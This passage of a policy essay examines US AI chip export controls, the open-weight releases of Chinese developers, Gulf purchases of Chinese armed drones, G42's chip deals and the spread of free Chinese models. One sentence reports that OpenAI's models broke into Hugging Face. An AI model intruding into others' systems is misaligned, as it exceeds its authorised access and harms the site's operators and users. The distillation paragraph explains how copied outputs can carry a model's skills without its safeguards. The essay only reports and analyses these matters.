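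It is not known how many of those months resulted from the controls. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it can't show whether the gap was different before them. The gap in hacking ability also narrowed while the controls were in force. A delay helps only if defenders use the time.

A third option was to sell chips with safety conditions. BIS attached a long list of conditions to the H200, including that buyers provide lists of remote users, but it did not ask them to publish a risk framework or share test results. Beijing might well have refused such terms, given how it treated the chips it was offered on easier ones.

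### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

Anthropic switched Fable 5 off worldwide within hours of receiving the June letter. Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3, because it published the weights under its own licence, as TechInformed reports, and cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. For models with dangerous abilities, UK AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026, so unsupervised copies can soon do whatever the best closed models can do now.

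Chip scarcity is a plausible reason Chinese companies publish their models. A company without enough chips to serve the world can give its model away and let others supply the hardware. In February 2025, DeepSeek temporarily stopped accepting new payments for its API because it was short of servers. Publishing also lets foreign customers who are reluctant to send their data to China run the models elsewhere.

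The timing fits less well with the idea that chip scarcity led Chinese companies to publish their models. Meta, which had plenty of chips, released Llama 2 for others to run in July 2023, and Alibaba released its first Qwen models a month later. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company publishes partly to attract talented people and earn respect. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed while giving smaller ones away, even though the same chip shortage affected all of them. Scarcity probably adds to Chinese companies' reasons for publishing, but they would have most of those reasons anyway because they compete for users and engineers.

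Openness also makes these models easier to inspect. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on rented H200s and B200s without asking the company for help, but it could run only some of its tests on Kimi K3 while Moonshot was still hosting it. UK AISI uses open weights for some of its research. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself, The Decoder reports. Outsiders can examine a finished Chinese model more freely than an American one, but they know much less about the training runs behind it or the models a company doesn't release.

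Exclusion may do more harm through distillation. Anthropic, which does not sell to Chinese companies, alleged in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer had used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A model trained on such exchanges can pick up the original model's skills without its safeguards, some of which are filters and monitoring outside the model. The Decoder suggests that distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 did badly at exploits, since a model that refuses to write attacks provides few examples to copy.

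### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The controls have not stopped the United States and China from talking about AI safety. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks in November 2023, two weeks after Washington tightened the chip rules. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first formal talks on AI, where the Chinese side complained about American restrictions. No second round took place before President Biden left office, but in November 2024 he and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China did suspend nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024, but it blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

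Both governments still say they worry about AI's risks, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The controls seem to have made the talks more quarrelsome and given Beijing a grievance to raise at the start. It is harder to argue that the controls prevented an agreement, since neither government has offered the other limits on its own developers.

The United States could in principle use chips to bargain with China. The Trump administration has already used part of that leverage on trade, letting Nvidia sell the H200 to China after a summit with Xi while collecting a 25 percent tariff. Beijing's decision to leave 600,000 of those chips in Hong Kong suggests that offering them would now win fewer concessions than it would have in 2023.

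The Entity List has done more direct damage. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu, citing help to China's military, eight months after Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments. In March it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which a year earlier had helped host a meeting where Chinese and Western scientists drew up red lines for dangerous AI. The military concerns may have been sound. But the two organisations had done more than most in China to show safe conduct, and the list gives Chinese companies no way to be removed by acting more safely.

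## Buyers with a choice of supplier: armed drones and Gulf AI chips

China responded to American chip controls partly by building up its own chip industry, which few other countries could afford to do. A smaller country that can't buy from the US has to find another seller, and critics of export controls warn that the other seller will scrutinize buyers less. That is roughly what happened with armed drones in the Middle East in the 2010s. It has hardly happened with AI chips there, because China has had few to export, but anyone can download the leading Chinese AI models for free.

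### Why Gulf states bought Chinese drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary agreement that the United States and six other countries reached in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Its 35 current members should nearly always refuse to export drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). This limit made sense in 1987 because most drones then flew one-way missions or stayed close to home, but it still covered later drones that could stay in the air for hours and return to base.

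China never joined, but it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. It says the drones it exports fall just under the limit. One of them, the Wing Loong II, carries 480 kilograms.

Iraq asked for armed American drones and Washington refused. Jordan tried for years without success, according to Defense.info's *UAV Sales to the Middle East*. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) could buy only a version of the American Predator that could not carry weapons. All three then bought from China, as did Saudi Arabia. Estimates of how many drones they bought differ widely:

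| Buyer | Main Chinese models | First purchase | RUSI count | LSE count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Wing Loong, Wing Loong II | 2011 | at least 10 | 40 |
| Saudi Arabia | CH-4, Wing Loong II | 2014 | 7 | 70 |
| Iraq | CH-4B | 2015 | 4 | 12 |
| Jordan | CH-4B | 2016 | 2 | 6 |

The lower counts come from *Countries*, part of a study by RUSI, a London defence institute, and the higher ones from *Wings Along the BRI* by Alden, Krol and colleagues, published by the London School of Economics. Most of the dates come from The Diplomat's *Droning On* (2022). CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*, based on SIPRI's records, shows that the UAE received 22 percent of the 181 drones China exported between 2008 and 2018, or about 40, so RUSI's figures are probably too low.

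RUSI's *United Arab Emirates* places the UAE's purchase of Chinese drones soon after an American refusal to sell, and dates the country's interest in drones only to 2013. If the first Wing Loongs came in 2011, as The Diplomat and Defense News (2021) report, that refusal may not have caused the purchase. RUSI also suggests that the UAE bought Chinese drones partly to persuade Washington to sell it armed American ones.

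Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, reprinted from Foreign Affairs, counts 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of them bought from China, while the United States sold only to France. In *Who's prone to drone*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) tested what made countries likely to get armed drones from 1994 onwards. Whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference until 2010. After that, non-democracies became significantly more likely to get them, a change they attribute to China's entry into the market.

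### How well the drones worked

Buyers told RUSI's researchers that American drones performed better, but Chinese ones were cheaper and arrived quickly. Iraq got the most use out of the Chinese drones. Its air force claimed more than 260 strikes by mid-2018, many of them against Islamic State vehicle bombs, according to RUSI's *Iraq*. Iraq could also buy Chinese missiles when it needed them, whereas the slower American sales process had left it short of Hellfire missiles early in the war.

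The Lead Inspector General's *Lead IG Report to the U.S. Congress* (2019) found that only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s was fully fit for missions by mid-2019. Critics of Chinese drones often cite this figure, but Iraq also had trouble maintaining its American-made ScanEagle drones. The same page reports that they had flown only two sorties since March, partly because a maintenance contract had lapsed. Jordan's experience is stronger evidence against the CH-4. It put its drones up for sale in June 2019, and Algeria reportedly rejected the type after two crashed in tests, according to TWZ's *Only One Of Iraq’s Chinese CH-4B Drones Is Mission Capable*.

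The United States refused to let Chinese drones connect to the command systems it had supplied, because it feared they would leak information. The Emiratis kept using their unarmed American Predators for sensitive surveillance. The Saudis mostly continued to fly jets, and RUSI's *Saudi Arabia* concludes that they wanted drones mainly for prestige.

### Who watched how buyers used them

A 2015 policy required buyers of American drones to follow international humanitarian and human rights law and barred them from using the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. The State and Commerce Departments check how buyers use American exports, and Washington can cut off spare parts and ammunition. At one point, even France needed American permission to deploy its armed Reapers.

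Chinese crews often flew a new customer's first missions and trained its operators. According to RUSI's *Key Findings*, they did not appear to insist on any particular procedures and taught buyers to use the drones as they wished. The Chinese government cared mainly that the buyers were states and not armed groups. But some Wing Loong drones soon seem to have gone from the UAE to an armed group, Khalifa Haftar's forces in eastern Libya, in breach of an arms embargo.

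It is less certain that American conditions would have prevented this. CNN reported in 2019 that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had passed American-made armoured vehicles to militias in Yemen, despite promising not to. RUSI also found no consistent difference in behaviour between states that bought Chinese drones and states that built their own. The UAE, Iran and Turkey all used drones for strikes abroad that they would probably have thought too risky with piloted aircraft. RUSI could not compare these states with Middle Eastern states flying armed American drones, because no state in the region had any.

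On balance, the refusals moved some sales to a seller that imposed fewer conditions, and probably worsened oversight, though they didn't necessarily cause the misuse. Washington also couldn't threaten to withhold parts for drones it hadn't sold.

### Washington loosens its rule

The first Trump administration relaxed its drone export policy in April 2018. In July 2020 it decided to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres per hour, including the Predator and the Reaper, as if they belonged to the agreement's less sensitive category. The Biden administration kept that change. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone sales much as it reviews sales of fighter aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* cites a Reuters report that this could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers.

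Changing the rule did not immediately bring the customers back. The Trump administration approved a sale of armed drones to the UAE in late 2020, but the Emiratis suspended talks on the package a year later, partly because they objected to American conditions, including some about Huawei's role in their telephone networks. They had wanted American drones for years, but by then they had another supplier and could do without them.

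China remains a supplier to the Gulf. In March 2026 it reportedly agreed to help build a $5 billion factory in Jeddah that would make 48 Wing Loong-3 drones a year, though neither government has confirmed this. *How Iran war is giving China an opening in Gulf drone market* (Al-Monitor, 2026) still describes Chinese equipment as more a supplement to Western systems than a substitute. The Gulf states therefore have two suppliers, which makes it harder for anyone to impose conditions on them.

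### Satellites without American parts

Satellite makers found a similar way round American rules. Until the late 1990s the United States let China launch American-built satellites. According to Lewis, this helped the Chinese improve their rockets, but it also let dozens of American experts inspect the rockets and monitor the launches. Congress then moved commercial satellites onto the arms-export list from March 1999, under rules known as ITAR. European manufacturers responded by advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, with no parts that needed an American arms licence. In 2007 China launched one built by the Franco-Italian company Thales Alenia Space.

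The "ITAR-free" satellites were less independent of American parts than advertised. In 2013 the American company Aeroflex agreed to pay an $8 million penalty for misclassifying electronic parts that had ended up in foreign satellites, and Thales Alenia gave up its ITAR-free line. Even so, American suppliers had lost business, and American experts had lost the chance to observe Chinese rockets at launches. In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the more flexible Commerce Department rules.

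### G42 gives up Chinese equipment

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. The company had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies, and American officials worried that advanced chips sold to G42 would reach China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Soon afterwards the company sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance.

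Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and put its president, Brad Smith, on the board. The two companies also signed an agreement on security and the responsible use of AI, worked out with the US and UAE governments. G42 gave up an existing supplier to get a better one, the opposite of what the drone buyers did. The buyers probably chose differently because of what each seller could offer. The United States would not sell armed drones on any terms the UAE could meet, but it would sell chips in exchange for dropping Huawei, and China had no chips as good.

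In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home, and to align its rules with American ones to keep chips from forbidden users. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to supply 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating in the UAE. Saudi Arabia's new state-backed AI company, Humain, announced large purchases from Nvidia and AMD the same week.

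In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for each of G42 and Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 35,000 GB300s match about 135,000 H100s, 2.7 times what the abandoned 2025 rule would have allowed a whole middle-tier country over three years.

The UAE gained much more in July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved it into Country Group A:5, alongside Germany and other close partners. Its government and approved companies no longer need licences for advanced AI chips. The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). Other companies do not get this access, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades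 UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The same rule removed some licence requirements for missiles and drones (Morrison Foerster, *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, 2026).

The Commerce Department promoted the UAE partly for its assurances about protecting American technology, but it also cited Emirati help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February, along with trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. China moved up a tier in the 1980s for similarly diplomatic reasons. A government hoping to follow the UAE would conclude that an alliance and a sovereign wealth fund matter more than well-guarded data centres. Saudi Arabia has also courted Washington, but it remains in a group whose buyers need licences.

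### Chips promised and chips delivered

The announcements contain much more information about export permissions than about deliveries. The clearest delivery figure comes from Microsoft, which said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE. That is about 6,800 H100s, if Microsoft was comparing them by TPP. Microsoft had also received licences to ship GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s.

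The first stage of the Abu Dhabi campus is a cluster called Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI to use. In late October 2026, its first 200 megawatts were not yet running but were expected to start by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. A rack of 72 GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so 200 megawatts could run roughly 100,000 of the chips before counting the power for cooling. That is close to G42's reported share of one year's chips under the May 2025 plan.

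Iran's wartime attacks on the UAE and its neighbours have made physical security a more pressing condition than expected in 2025. Nvidia says its plans for the region have not changed (Combs 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). The Gulf states have made themselves dependent on Nvidia (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*).

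None of the published terms for the Gulf requires G42 or Humain to test models for dangerous abilities, share the results with a government or allow an outside evaluation. The Microsoft agreement comes closest because it mentions responsible AI, but it is a promise between companies and its details are not public. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes, as its central condition, that importers have working safety rules. Chips have gone to the Gulf without that condition.

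G42 and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute signed the Seoul AI safety commitments in May 2024, and G42 published a framework for frontier risks in early 2025. Zhipu signed the same commitments and Washington still blacklisted it, so developers would not learn from either case that safety work affects access to chips. Washington missed an opportunity with G42, which had already given up Huawei and sold its Chinese investments to get chips and would probably have accepted a duty to test its models as well.

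### Huawei's small export offer

If the drone pattern repeated, a country short of American chips would turn to Huawei. Malaysia briefly seemed to be doing so. On 19 May 2025 its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 servers with Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026 to run DeepSeek models. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later. Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia.

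At eight chips per server, 3,000 servers would have taken 24,000 chips, or 12 percent of the most that BIS thought Huawei could make that year. Chinese buyers were already competing for Huawei's chips. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand only a few thousand of its older 910B chips, and had not completed a deal. It offered its newest systems only through remote access to data centres in China.

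Scarcity is only part of the explanation. Six days before the Malaysian announcement, BIS had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could break American export law, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. A Malaysian company that bought them also risked losing access to American chips. Washington had no comparable threat to make against buyers of Chinese drones, because it was already refusing to sell them American ones.

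Huawei has also said it would start selling AI chips in South Korea in 2026. Korean companies can buy Nvidia's chips freely, so sales there would be better evidence of whether Huawei's Ascend chips can compete than sales to a country with no alternative. If Huawei's production grows as planned, countries that the US refuses to supply may have a real choice of chips by the end of the decade. Washington will then find it much harder to win the conditions it can attach now, as it found when it offered the UAE armed drones in 2020.

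### Free Chinese models

Chinese AI models are already plentiful, and factory capacity doesn't limit their supply. Each additional download costs the developer almost nothing. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8 percent for American developers. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, since one company's automated systems may download the same file many times.

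Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. DeepSeek's share was about half in Belarus and Cuba and over 40 percent in Russia, where American companies offer little or no service. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and had to infer these figures, but they fit the claim that people turn to whatever supplier will serve them. The figures cover DeepSeek's own chatbot, though. The company can see what people ask that chatbot, but not what they ask a copy they have downloaded and run themselves.

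Some organisations build on Chinese models even though nobody refused them American technology. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen as the base for a Southeast Asian language model, having earlier used American models. In Uganda, the non-profit Sunbird AI built its Sunflower model for local languages on Qwen. Latam-GPT, a Latin American project led from Chile, chose Meta's Llama instead. These developers needed a good model that they could adapt without asking permission, and the best free ones increasingly came from China.

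The UAE shows how little the chip conditions affect this choice. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen. G42 had removed Chinese hardware to satisfy Washington, but no American rule prevented it from using a Chinese model. The university has since trained its own base model for a later version. Using Qwen did not by itself make K2 Think unsafe, but whoever adapts an open model becomes responsible for its safeguards, and the Gulf agreements do not cover how G42 handles them.

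An open-weight model comes with even less supervision than a Chinese drone. A drone buyer still needs missiles, spare parts and often a Chinese instructor, so someone knows where the drone is and could cut off those supplies. Moonshot and Alibaba do not know who has copied their weights, and official tests have found weak safeguards in several Chinese models. American chip sellers still have some influence over anyone who wants to offer a model to a large public, but not over a small group with a few rented servers.

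### The American AI export programme

Washington has begun to compete for these customers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Under the program, the government asks groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a full package of chips, data systems, models and applications, and supports the packages it chooses with loans and diplomacy. This seems to fit Lewis's view that the United States should capture markets instead of restricting them.

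The programme requires companies to include measures to secure their models, so it could also be used to impose safety conditions. A buyer that takes the whole package gets its model from a developer that can monitor misuse and its chips from a seller that can report on large clusters. But an American package has to compete with Chinese models that are free and that nobody can withdraw. The June 2026 order made competing harder, because foreign customers had just seen an American model disappear overnight. Chatham House had warned in April that middle powers should be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control. A written guarantee of continued access, in return for safety testing, would give foreign customers a reason to accept the conditions, but the programme's founding order does not offer one.
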